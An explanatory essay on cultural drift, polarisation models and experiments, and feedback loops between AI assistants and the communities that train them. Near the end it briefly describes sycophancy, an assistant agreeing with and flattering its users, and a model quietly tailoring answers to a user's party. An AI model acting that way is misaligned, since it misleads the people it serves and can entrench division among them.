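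An assistant that presents a community's current teaching as final would make it harder for that community to change its mind. Lehrer (2025) argues for morally diverse AI systems in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, partly because a flaw in one universal system could affect billions of people. Lehrer also praises religious assistants for their strict limits. Rebbe.io draws only on rabbinic sources, and Magisterium AI declines to speculate on some questions that divide the Church. These limits make the assistants more predictable, but they may also leave out a tradition's dissenters. For example, an assistant that relied on the approved teaching of Philadelphia's Quakers in 1738 would have left out Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who opposed slavery.

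## Competition between cultures and the risk of a single world culture

A community can also keep a harmful norm because nobody can notice the harm. The effects of a norm about marriage or child-rearing may take generations to appear, and if every other community has the same norm, there is nothing to compare it with. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), the American economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the world is now in this position, a problem he calls *cultural drift*.

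### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts by distinguishing things people can change on their own from things they can't. A shop can try new accounting software whatever other shops do. But a couple who want to marry at 20 and have six children will find it much harder if their friends, employers and schools all expect people to study until 25 and have two. Norms about marriage, work, education and status belong to a whole culture, and anyone who departs from them is at a disadvantage. Hanson compares these norms to the features that define a species, rather than those that vary among its members.

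Trial and error within a culture won't do much to improve a norm that people there can't easily vary. Hanson thinks such norms improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the successful ones replace the others, which requires many cultures.

On his account, both conditions held three hundred years ago. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures were largely independent and slow to change, and war, famine and disease often struck them. When one drifted into harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Nation states then merged these cultures into a few hundred national ones, and a worldwide elite has since merged those into one. Wealth, health and peace now keep almost every culture alive. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to make much difference.

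Meanwhile, circumstances change faster. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years, whereas the population used to take about a thousand years to double. People also admire activists who campaign for large changes in norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether a culture with the new norms would last. Hanson concludes that shared norms are changing quickly with almost nothing to correct them. His main evidence is falling birth rates, and he suspects that cultural drift has also contributed to mental illness, drug addiction and overspending on medicine and education.

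The argument depends on selection as much as on variety. Suppose each culture's norms change at random over a century. Most changes to something that works are harmful, so the average change is −0.5 points, and about two thirds of cultures end up within one point of that. At the end of the century, copies of the surviving cultures replace the worst ones.

| Number of cultures | Cultures that others replace | Average change over the century |
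|---|---|---|
| 100 | Worst 50 | +0.3 |
| 100 | Worst 5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Worse one | +0.1 |
| 1 | None | −0.5 |

A hundred cultures that hardly compete are almost as vulnerable to cultural drift as a single culture. Giving a hundred communities their own assistants would therefore do little to limit this drift unless the communities with bad norms lost members or changed those norms.

Hanson uses "cultural drift" to mean any cultural change that selection doesn't correct, and eight billion people can suffer from it together. This differs from the random loss of ideas, which is worst in small groups. Drift in Hanson's sense may even have a predictable direction. He suspects, for example, that rich societies are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion and self-control. Merging communities protects their ideas from random loss but makes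 Hanson's kind of drift harder to correct, because fewer cultures are left to compete.

### Whether norms that last are good

Hanson calls a norm "adaptive" if it helps the people who hold it to persist. He thinks that if present trends continued, the world's population and economy would soon peak and decline, innovation would stop, and insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, would come to dominate. He says these groups double every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would number nearly 10 billion after three centuries if its birth rate never fell and nobody left.

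A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, objects that this outcome would be an example of selection working. It argues that if the Amish replace everyone else, the better-adapted culture has won, and Hanson regrets the loss of things his own culture values, such as technology and liberalism. Hanson accepted much of this in a comment on the post. He wrote that people who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent Christian culture from replacing it, and that looking at cultures from outside is useful because it reveals the threat.

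Hanson's other defence is that a culture has to survive to achieve anything else in the long run. That is true of the culture itself, but its ideas can sometimes outlive it. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, have almost died out, yet people still copy their furniture. Hanson could answer that furniture is easy to copy and that few people copied the celibacy. Even so, survival is a poor guide to moral quality, since slave societies lasted for centuries.

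The forecast of decline is also doubtful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, calls the claim about innovation the weakest part of his case. Hanson relies on an economic model by Charles Jones in which fewer people produce fewer ideas, but Jones says the results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson admires, think universities and research institutions have made discovery less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. If Hanson were wrong about innovation, uncorrected norms would still be a general worry, but a much less urgent one.

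### Whether a culture can correct itself

Britain abolished slavery because people argued, testified, campaigned and rebelled, and no rival culture had to replace British culture. So at least some shared norms can improve from within. By Hanson's definition, though, the abolitionists were cultural activists. Argument moves a culture towards what its members find persuasive, and a change can be morally right without helping the culture to last.

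This is a serious problem for norms whose effects are slow and spread over everyone, such as those that affect birth rates. It is less serious when a norm has victims who can speak. Even governments that know about a problem may be unable to fix it. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* observes that most national attempts to engineer a culture have failed, some with terrifying results.

Argument also works better when people can compare cultures. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, but it is hard to tell how much late marriage, long schooling, city life and contraception each contributed, because the four tend to appear together. A few communities that had kept early marriage but were otherwise modern would provide useful evidence. No culture would have to die out to provide it, so variety is valuable even to people who reject Hanson's view of selection.

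Hanson himself is looking for gentler methods. In October 2026, he proposed "directed culture trials", warning that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than "mass death and fragmentation".

### Whether the world has one culture

In *Libertarianism as Deep Multiculturalism* (2024), Hanson argues that the cultural differences people notice are mostly shallow and can persist within a single world culture. Modern societies tolerate and even celebrate variety in clothes, food, music, accents and holidays. They are much less tolerant of what he calls deep differences, which are differences in how people marry, raise children, work, fight wars and treat the dying.

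Hanson's claim is too strong as a description of what people believe. In the World Values Survey, the most common answers differ a good deal across Xu and colleagues' five countries. He could reply that his claim is mainly about elites, and that schooling, medicine and careers are converging even where opinions are not. The worldwide fall in birth rates fits this convergence, but it could also be the result of many cultures responding separately to wealth and contraception.

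A reader of Hanson's post *The End of Culture* thinks the larger change is in the opposite direction, from mass culture to individual cultures, and that AI may take this further by giving each person a private supply of media. This would produce plenty of variety, but not the kind Hanson wants. Competition between cultures needs groups of people who live by the same norms, and a billion people with personalised assistants might not form any such groups.

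### What selection costs the people inside

When famine or war corrected a culture's norms, the people who suffered had seldom chosen those norms, and many of them were children. *Our Big Oops* acknowledges that bringing back poverty, war and disease would cause severe harm. Hanson thinks that dividing the world into many small, insular groups with deep differences would also help, but that it would be hard to enforce and would come at "a great cost to innovation". He isn't confident that any of these remedies would be enough.

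Hanson believes that technology and business practices are still improving at record rates, so his case for fragmentation applies to norms. He expects fragmentation to make technical discovery worse.

Selection between communities can be less cruel if people leave failing communities or if communities copy successful ones. But this openness also tends to remove the differences between communities. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that paying for more unusual communities would achieve little unless they were very insular, because their children would join the majority culture. Insularity also makes a community harder to leave, and leaving is one of the few ways a bad norm can lose followers without anybody dying.

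### Digital minds

Hanson has also considered whether AI could restart competition between cultures. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), he expects very strong selection among human-level AIs and "ems", which are computer emulations of human brains. Their makers could copy them faster than the economy could grow, so without regulation their wages would fall to subsistence. Poverty or war could then wipe out their cultures, as happened to peasant cultures in the past.

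He is less sure about variety. Cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might manage the change from humans to AIs in different ways. He sees no reason for digital minds' norms to drift more slowly than ours. If humans kept digital minds from developing their own cultures, he thinks civilisation as a whole would keep drifting.

In a later post, *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is "a bit more optimistic", provided that human-level AI arrives before civilisation declines. Most people don't want markets to control more of human life, but they seem to mind less if markets control AIs. Competition for profit could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they force them to keep human values.

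One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. The earlier difficulty with the word "adaptive" is more dangerous here, because a market would favour AI cultures that earn money and get copied, and nothing in Hanson's argument ensures that these would be good for people. His hope also depends on AIs that can depart from human values. An assistant trained to follow a community's values is closer to what he fears will block the solution.

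### When competition between groups protects variety

Competition between groups could also affect how people use the assistants they already have. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) compare people who use AI as a *complement* with people who use it as a *substitute*. For example, someone with an essay to write might ask the AI for suggestions and then write it alone, or have the AI write it.

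They built on Henrich's model of the netmakers and assume that AI lowers both α (the typical copy's shortfall) and β (the spread of results). In their main example, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, and using it as a substitute cuts both by half. Without AI, α is 1 and β is 0.5. Putting these values into Henrich's formula for a group of 1,000 gives the following results:

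| How people use AI | Average newcomer's shortfall from the best person | Group's gain in skill per generation if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| As a complement | 0.53 | 2.76 |
| As a substitute | 0.36 | 1.37 |

Each person does best by using AI as a substitute, but a group in which everyone does this improves only half as fast, because unusually good results become rare. With these cuts, substitution would be better for the group only if α were more than about 11 times β, and a group of 1,000 would be losing a skill that difficult anyway.

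In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, the harm from using AI as a substitute took time to appear. A population where a tenth of the people began by using AI as a substitute had higher median skill early on than one where a tenth began by using it as a complement, but the second population overtook it after 18 generations. People in the model also copy each other's way of using AI, and they are more likely to copy someone more skilled: they copy an equally skilled person half the time and a person who is 0.2 points better 88 per cent of the time. When all three kinds of user mixed freely, substitution always took over.

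Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. At first, one group had no AI users, a tenth of the second used AI as a complement, and a tenth of the third used it as a substitute. People learned skills only within their own group but sometimes copied an outsider's way of using AI. If the groups were separate enough, the group with complement users had time to become more skilled than the others before substitution spread to it. Outsiders who met its members then noticed their greater skill and copied how they used AI, until most of the population used it as a complement.

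Complement use needed strong boundaries between groups to spread reliably. In one simulation, it spread when people looked within their own group 85 per cent of the time, but over 100 runs with somewhat different settings, it spread reliably only above about 90 per cent. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes spread by chance, but substitution later displaced it.

In this version of group selection, members of losing groups change their habits instead of dying. The process requires a skill that outsiders can see and compare, so it suits programming or music better than morals. Groups in the model also cannot learn skills from each other, so it leaves out the learning that strong boundaries would prevent. The effects of AI in the model are assumed rather than measured, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model has not been properly validated either.

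The paper recommends both diverse models and boundaries between organisations, but everyone in its simulations uses the same AI system. The separation between people protected variety there. A hospital using a general assistant could get the same protection if it had its own working habits and its staff learned mostly from each other.

### What tailored assistants would have to change

Tailored assistants could help with cultural drift only if they gave different advice about how to live. Suppose two congregations ask how to care for a widow with dementia. One assistant quotes the Psalms and the other quotes the Buddha, but both recommend a care home near her daughter's job. In Hanson's terms, this is a shallow difference. It would be a deep one if the second assistant told the daughter to care for her mother at home and told the congregation to make up the daughter's lost wages.

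Current models hold very similar values, so giving an assistant a library of sacred texts or changing its tone would probably not be enough to produce distinctive advice. The advice would also have to stay distinctive for decades, because people need that long to see the effects of a norm about families. Developers replace the underlying model far more often, and each replacement could bring the advice back towards the average.

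Law limits which of an assistant's suggestions a community can follow. An assistant could recommend apprenticeship at 12, but parents who followed the advice would be breaking the law in most countries. *Libertarianism as Deep Multiculturalism* recounts, following the legal scholar William Stuntz, how American localities had great freedom to make different laws until a series of moral campaigns imposed national standards. The paper's list includes the campaigns against alcohol and drugs, but also the one against slavery. A world with deeper differences between communities would still need to decide which norms to forbid everywhere.

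## When divided communities stop learning from each other

Separate communities benefit from each other's discoveries only if they are willing to use them. Suppose a congregation and a union branch each spend two years working out how to look after members with dementia, then share their results. If the congregation sees the union as a political enemy, it may dismiss the union's results without trying them. The two would then learn roughly as little from each other as if they were sealed, even though they have the second arrangement, separate assistants with regular exchange.

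*Polarisation* can mean that groups move apart in opinion, or that they come to dislike and distrust each other. Either can happen alone, but in the best-known models each reinforces the other.

### When contact drives people apart

Flache and Macy (2011), in *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, simulated 100 people who live in 20 "caves" of five. Each person has an opinion on two issues, on a scale from −1 to +1, and at first knows only the others in the same cave. In one version, people only move towards their contacts' opinions, and they move further towards contacts who are already similar to them. In the other version, they also move away from any contact whose opinions differ from theirs by more than 1 on average, which is half the greatest possible distance.

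Flache and Macy then added about 29 links between random people. They measured polarisation on a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to about 1, when two equal camps disagree completely about everything.

| | Polarisation with no links between caves | Polarisation with about 29 links |
|---|---|---|
| People only imitate | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| People also move away from those unlike them | 0.23 | 0.5 |

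In the second version, most isolated caves settle on moderate opinions, but a few split into extremes because some of their members happened to start far apart. Links between caves then spread the split to others. Suppose an extremist at +1 on both issues meets two moderates from another cave, one at +0.1 and one at −0.1. The first is 0.9 away and drifts towards the extremist. The second is 1.1 away and moves slightly in the other direction, which widens the gap and makes the next push stronger. The extremist doesn't move. In one run, 14 of the 20 isolated caves agreed on moderate opinions. With links, the only cave to avoid the split was one that had no links to the others.

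Polarisation rose even when Flache and Macy added the links after every cave had settled. This casts some doubt on the hope that communities can develop separately and then meet, as the pairs did in the remedy game. But players of that game could all see the scores and had no reason to dislike each other.

The effect also depended on which caves were linked. When the caves stood in a ring and each already had a link to the next, adding 20 links between neighbouring caves did not change polarisation. Adding 20 links between randomly chosen caves raised it from about 0.4 to 0.55, because people in distant caves were more likely to differ sharply. This gives some support to Gaus's idea that opponents should learn from each other through intermediaries, although the extra local links didn't reduce polarisation.

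Polarisation almost vanished when the model had ten issues instead of two. Two strangers with random opinions are far enough apart to repel each other about 17 per cent of the time with two issues, but less than 2 per cent of the time with ten. So a church and a union that deal with each other over schools, football and funerals as well as abortion may be less likely to polarise than a pair that meet only to argue about abortion. However, people who disagree about one political issue tend to disagree about others, so real opinions are less varied than the model's.

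The whole result depends on Flache and Macy's assumption that people shift their opinions away from those of people they dislike. If people rarely do this, the first row of the table is the better guide.

### Ignoring the other side's evidence

No opinion in that model is better than any other. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) asked whether a community could also split when one side is right and everyone wants the truth.

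The dispute over Lyme disease, an infection that ticks carry, is a real example. Some doctors believe that the infection can persist after a normal course of antibiotics and that much longer courses help. Most doctors, including Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, think the lingering symptoms have other causes. Both sides treat Lyme patients and can read the same studies, but many in the majority think the doctors who favor longer treatment are quacks, and those doctors think their opponents have sold out to industry. By the 1990s Steere was getting death threats from patients.

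O'Connor and Weatherall started from Zollman's model, in which doctors choose between an old drug and a new one and share their results. They added a rule for how much a doctor believes someone else's report:

c = 1 − min(1, dm) × (1 − p)

Here c is how sure the doctor is that the reported results are genuine, and d is the distance between the two doctors' beliefs. The multiplier m sets how quickly distrust grows with distance, and p is the probability the doctor would have given such results beforehand. If the two doctors agree, c is 1 and the report counts in full. Once dm reaches 1, c is no higher than p and the report doesn't change the doctor's beliefs. When m is 2, this happens at a distance of 50 percentage points.

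The next table extends one of their examples. The new drug works for either 60 or 40 per cent of patients, and nobody knows which. A doctor who is 60 per cent confident in it treats ten patients, and seven recover.

| Confidence in the new drug before the trial | Afterwards, if everyone trusts the report | Afterwards, if m is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the doctor who ran it) | 88% | 88% |
| 30% | 68% | 45% |
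| 20% | 56% | 27% |

With full trust, both sceptics would now prefer the new drug and start collecting data on it themselves, but with distrust neither does. The good evidence moved the more sceptical one in the right direction, but it convinced the doctor who ran the trial faster. The gap between them has therefore widened to 61 points, and the sceptic will ignore that doctor's next result entirely.

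Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the simulations ended in a permanent split, 40 per cent in agreement on the better drug, and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, and a single permanent holdout was enough for a community to count as split. The more reliable finding is that more distrust left more doctors with the false belief. When doctors discounted evidence from those they distrusted but never ignored it entirely, everyone eventually agreed, though it typically took two or three times as long.

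Every doctor in the model already sees every result, so a policy that only increased the flow of information between communities couldn't have prevented the split.

Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O’Connor, 2020) models people who investigate several questions at once and mistrust evidence from anyone whose beliefs differ from their own. They split into factions whose members agree on multiple questions. If a congregation and a union work this way, a quarrel about schools may stop them learning from each other about dementia.

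### What happens when people see opposing views

The best-known experiment on exposure to opposing views found some of the backlash that Flache and Macy's second version predicts. In October 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018) surveyed 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account passed on 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

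Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by an average of 0.12 points. The estimate was 0.60 points for those who followed the account closely enough to answer every question about its messages, but only 53 people did. Democrats became slightly more liberal, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

Bail and colleagues couldn't tell what caused the backlash. Participants may have been reacting to politicians and commentators, who are more extreme than ordinary voters, or to a month of extra political messages, whoever sent them. A month of messages from a friendly neighbour on the other side might have had quite a different effect.

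*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 23,377 American Facebook users around the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook showed half the participants fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, but Meta could not block the results.

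| Source of what people saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The change had no detectable effect on any of eight main measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people ordinarily differ). Bail and colleagues' more cautious estimate for Republicans was 0.11, just below that limit, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest.

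Several things may explain why such a large change to the feed had so little effect. Only about 7 per cent of what a typical user saw was about politics, and people also get information from television and friends. Participants partly undid the change by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to each opposing one. Three months is also short compared with the years that many had already spent on Facebook. Finally, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and avoided increasing it for ethical reasons. An increase might do more harm than a reduction does good.

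I think these experiments make both the hope and the fear about exposure look exaggerated. But neither measured whether people adopt useful ideas from the other side, which matters most for discovery. Someone could vote the same way and dislike the other party as much as before, yet still borrow its method of organising a food bank.

Divided communities may have plenty to learn from each other, because American groups differ less in their values than their politics suggests. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why Can't We All Get Along?* describes a study by the economists Klaus Desmet and Romain Wacziarg of answers to 76 questions on morals, religion and policy from 1972 to 2016. They divided Americans in 11 ways, including by age, income, religion and party, and found that most disagreement was within groups, not between them. The gaps between parties and between religions have widened since the late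 1990s, but other gaps have closed. In 1972, 80 per cent of people in the largest cities would have let an atheist give a speech against religion, compared with 58 per cent in the smallest places. By 2016 the figures were 80 and 78 per cent.

Desmet and Wacziarg's model suggests that a gap in values opens when groups stop mixing, which would explain why men and women differ so little. Similar values also make a neighbour's recommendation more useful, as the example of two communities with different standards for raising children shows. But the survey asked about values, and two groups can give nearly the same answers even if neither believes anything the other says.

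### Divided groups that did well

People can learn even when everyone in their group belongs to the same party. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, put Democrats and Republicans in separate groups and asked them politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing those of others in their group. According to *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019), a summary from the University of Pennsylvania, individual answers became 35 per cent more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although the parties had no contact.

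The usual explanation is that people who are nearly right tend to change their answers less. Suppose the true figure is 10 and three people guess 10, 12 and 38, for an average of 20. If the first person keeps their guess and the others move halfway to the average, the guesses become 10, 16 and 29, and the average improves to 18.3. This works only if some people start close to the truth. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* likewise finds that whether a crowd benefits from exchange depends on its first guesses as well as its network.

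So discussion within a like-minded community doesn't necessarily lead it into error. But the participants were trying to be accurate, and Becker points out that groups that want to stir up controversy may behave differently. The participants also made their first guesses alone. If they had all asked the same assistant first, they would have started with similar answers and had less to learn from each other.

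Mixed groups can also do well if nobody draws attention to their differences. *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* describes an online experiment in which conservatives and liberals interpreted climate information from NASA and saw each other's answers. Both sides became much more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. But when the researchers displayed party logos or showed participants each other's politics, the participants learned significantly less from equally good information.

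*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It studied about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. Each editor received a score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much they had contributed to liberal and conservative articles. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores, and software rated the quality of the articles. More polarised teams produced better articles in all three fields, even after controlling for article length, the number of editors and their experience.

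Each extra unit of polarisation multiplied the odds that a political article was in a higher quality class by about 19, compared with about 2 in the other two fields. But a full unit is the difference between a team of identical editors and one split evenly between the two extremes, and the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of 0.04 would multiply the odds by about 1.12, a modest benefit.

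Division seems to have helped by changing how editors discussed the articles. Polarised teams argued more but insulted each other less. They covered fewer topics in more varied words, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. One editor recalled a bitter dispute over a page about homosexuality but admitted the article was better for it. Balance seems to have mattered, because editors who tried alone to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group had nastier disputes, which often ended in bans.

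Shi and colleagues didn't assign editors to teams, so people who can work with opponents may simply be better editors. They argue that this is less of a problem because Wikipedia has only one article on each topic. Anyone who wants to influence Wikipedia's coverage of climate change has to deal with the other people editing that article.

Separate encyclopedias would remove that pressure. Something like this has happened with Croatian and Serbian, which are similar enough for speakers of one to read the other. Each has its own Wikipedia, and a small group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian one for about a decade. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the two, describes the political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength, and draws a parallel with Shi and colleagues' result. Two encyclopedias are a small sample, but they suggest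 a risk of fragmentation. If each community's assistant supplies its own account of a disputed topic, opponents no longer have to agree on a text.

### Disagreement and distrust

These groups all disagreed about politics, but the conditions in which they met were very different.

| Study | Shared task | Common rules | Source's politics visible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Republicans became more conservative |
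| Nyhan and colleagues | No | No | Often | No measurable change |
| Climate experiment without party labels | Yes | Yes | No | Both sides learned and the gap closed |
| Climate experiment with party labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less learning |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Better articles |

The evidence that the visibility of the source matters is the strongest, because the climate experiment changed the labels and kept the task the same. The evidence for shared tasks and common rules is weaker, because the studies with and without them also differ in many other ways. A shared task probably helps because people can't finish it while ignoring each other. Common rules let people object to a sentence without first settling who is right about politics.

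People disagree when they believe different things, and distrust each other when they discount evidence because of who supplied it. A union only disagrees with a congregation if it thinks home visits are a waste of time but would change its mind if the congregation's results were good enough. Meanwhile it will try another method, which adds to the variety. If the union distrusts the congregation so much that it won't look at the results, it has stopped learning from the congregation, however good those results are.

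A survey of opinions can't distinguish these two unions, because both would give the same answer about home visits. Recording how often each community adopts something that worked well for the other would be more useful. Disagreement of the first kind can end when the evidence comes in, so it can produce transient diversity. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, strong distrust makes the difference permanent, and the sceptics produce no new information because they only use a drug that everyone already understands.

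Some distrust is sensible. In 1954, American tobacco companies set up a research committee that claimed to investigate the health effects of smoking but selectively shared misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall cite another model, by Holman and Bruner, in which scientists do much better if they can learn to discount such a biased source. They suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other sources' data, rather than sources whose conclusions differ from one's own. This is harder and would be unfair to a lone dissenter who happened to be right, but it doesn't by itself divide people into camps.

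They also suggest asking a neutral party, such as an independent panel, to review the evidence on Lyme disease, since each side might trust someone whose beliefs are closer to its own. An assistant could try to play this role for a congregation and a union. It could describe the union's method and results before naming the union, or not name it at all. The climate experiment suggests that the congregation would then learn more. But an assistant that routinely left out its sources' names would also have left out the tobacco companies', so its users would have to rely on it to notice when a source had something to hide.

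## Whether AI assistants pull communities apart or together

AI assistants can carry ideas between communities that already trust or distrust each other, and they can also change how far apart those communities are. People's views shape the assistants, and the assistants' answers then shape people's views. If everyone uses the same model, this loop may draw them all towards one set of beliefs. But if there are several models, they may drift apart if each one learns from a single community.

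### One model that learns from everyone

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study the loop with a single shared model. They call it *lock-in* when a belief becomes so dominant that contrary evidence hardly moves it. In their mathematical model, a group of people are trying to estimate an unknown number, such as the share of dementia patients who benefit from music. They repeat these steps:

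1. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement.
2. Each person tells the AI their current estimate and how sure they are of it.
3. The AI combines all the estimates and announces the result.
4. Each person combines the announcement with their own measurements, as though the AI had separate evidence.

The fourth step is a mistake because the AI's estimate came partly from that person. People therefore count their own evidence twice and report inflated confidence to the AI, which passes it on to everyone else.

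The effect of feedback between people and their AI assistant depends on three quantities: the number of people (n), the weight the AI gives to each person's confidence (a), and the weight each person gives to the AI's confidence (b). One unit of confidence in the AI becomes b units in each person and returns to the AI as n × a × b units. If that product is below 1, the echoed confidence shrinks with each round trip, and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echoed confidence grows until it outweighs any new measurement, and the group stays stuck on whatever the early evidence suggested.

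With 1,000 people and both weights at 0.05, each unit of confidence comes back as 2.5 and grows to more than 9,000 after ten round trips. If the same people were split among ten assistants with 100 users each, the product would be 0.25 and no group would lock in. This favors fragmentation if the weights stay the same. But a model with few users may learn more from each one, and people may trust their own community's assistant more than a stranger's. If both weights rose above 0.1, all ten communities would lock in too, though probably on different errors.

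A locked-in group can also still come close to the right number, since the theorem proves only that it won't settle on exactly that number. A thousand people's early measurements would usually give quite a good estimate if they were independent. The danger is greater when the early evidence is biased, as it was when slaveholders supplied most of the accounts of slavery.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an expert authority that actually got its views from those 100 people. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average rose from near the middle to about 0.9. This is weak evidence about people, because one small model played every part, and the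 agents were told how much to trust the authority and never received any new evidence.

They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages and looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of the model came out. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety changed in the same direction, but only two of the changes were statistically significant.

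Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's, which doesn't fit a simple account of lock-in. The concepts people mention to a chatbot are also not the same as their beliefs, and a new version might attract different uses for reasons unrelated to any feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

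### Several models that learn from their own users

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe a loop in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from their feedback, and the resulting differences between models make the next users' choices more political. The loop continues only if all three steps happen.

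An earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans provides evidence for the first link. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The gap between the parties was 10 percentage points at first and 20 in the later, paid task.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the second link by training two copies of the same open model on *preference feedback*, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Simulated users supplied the feedback, based on how real Democrats and Republicans had answered Pew surveys. One copy's users were 90 per cent Democrats and the other's were 90 per cent Republicans. The copies then answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

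The two copies of a small Qwen model chose different answers on 41 per cent of the questions, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-OSS and 12 per cent for Mistral. Some of this may be chance variation in training, because the study had no comparison pair with identical feedback. But in all five runs with each model, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. Qwen's copies also diverged on subjects that Törnberg and colleagues had left out of the training. With gentler training, though, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on less than 4 per cent of questions.

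Mixing the two groups' feedback largely prevented the split. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, Törnberg and colleagues replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population:

| Feedback from the general population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

A simulation then combined the links. It has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). At each step, users tend to choose a model close to their own position. Each model then moves 5 per cent of the way towards the average of its users' feedback and 1 per cent of the way towards the centre of the scale.

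Small differences between the models grow only if users care enough about political fit. From the simulation's equations, the approximate condition is

0.41α > 1 + r/h

where α (alpha) is how strongly users respond to political fit, 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre, h is the 5 per cent and r is the 1 per cent. The tipping point is therefore an α of about 2.9. Raising the pull towards the centre to 5 per cent moves it to about 4.9.

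Törnberg and colleagues can't measure α directly, because the same gap between the parties' choices could come from a strong reaction to a small difference between models or a weak reaction to a large one. Their estimates are 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03, and only the last is above the tipping point of 2.9. People also tend to return to a model they have used before, as 71 per cent did in the experiment. Accounting for this habit lowers the tipping point to about 1.8, which three of the four estimates exceed. But people may return to a model because they like its politics, so this adjustment could count the same preference twice.

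Users in the simulation never change their minds, and no model becomes more extreme than its own audience's average view. So the loop can produce fragmentation without polarising people. In Qiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, people's beliefs change.

The assistants most people choose at present leave little room for this kind of sorting. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found that 44 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 8 per cent for Grok and 6 per cent for Claude. A 90 per cent partisan audience is therefore unrealistic for a general assistant, but 90 per cent may be too low for a denomination's own assistant, since nearly all its users might be members. The loop also depends on the maker training the assistant on its users' feedback, so Change Agent would break it by keeping its promise not to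 do this without an invitation.

A shared model could also give different answers to different people. When Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral on feedback labelled with each user's party, it changed its answer on about a fifth of questions depending on the party it was given. This might make separate models less necessary, but neighbours who use the same assistant could get different advice without knowing it.

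### What happens when people talk to a chatbot

Both loops depend on how a conversation affects the person having it. The usual worry is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. If a chatbot tells everyone they are right, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart.

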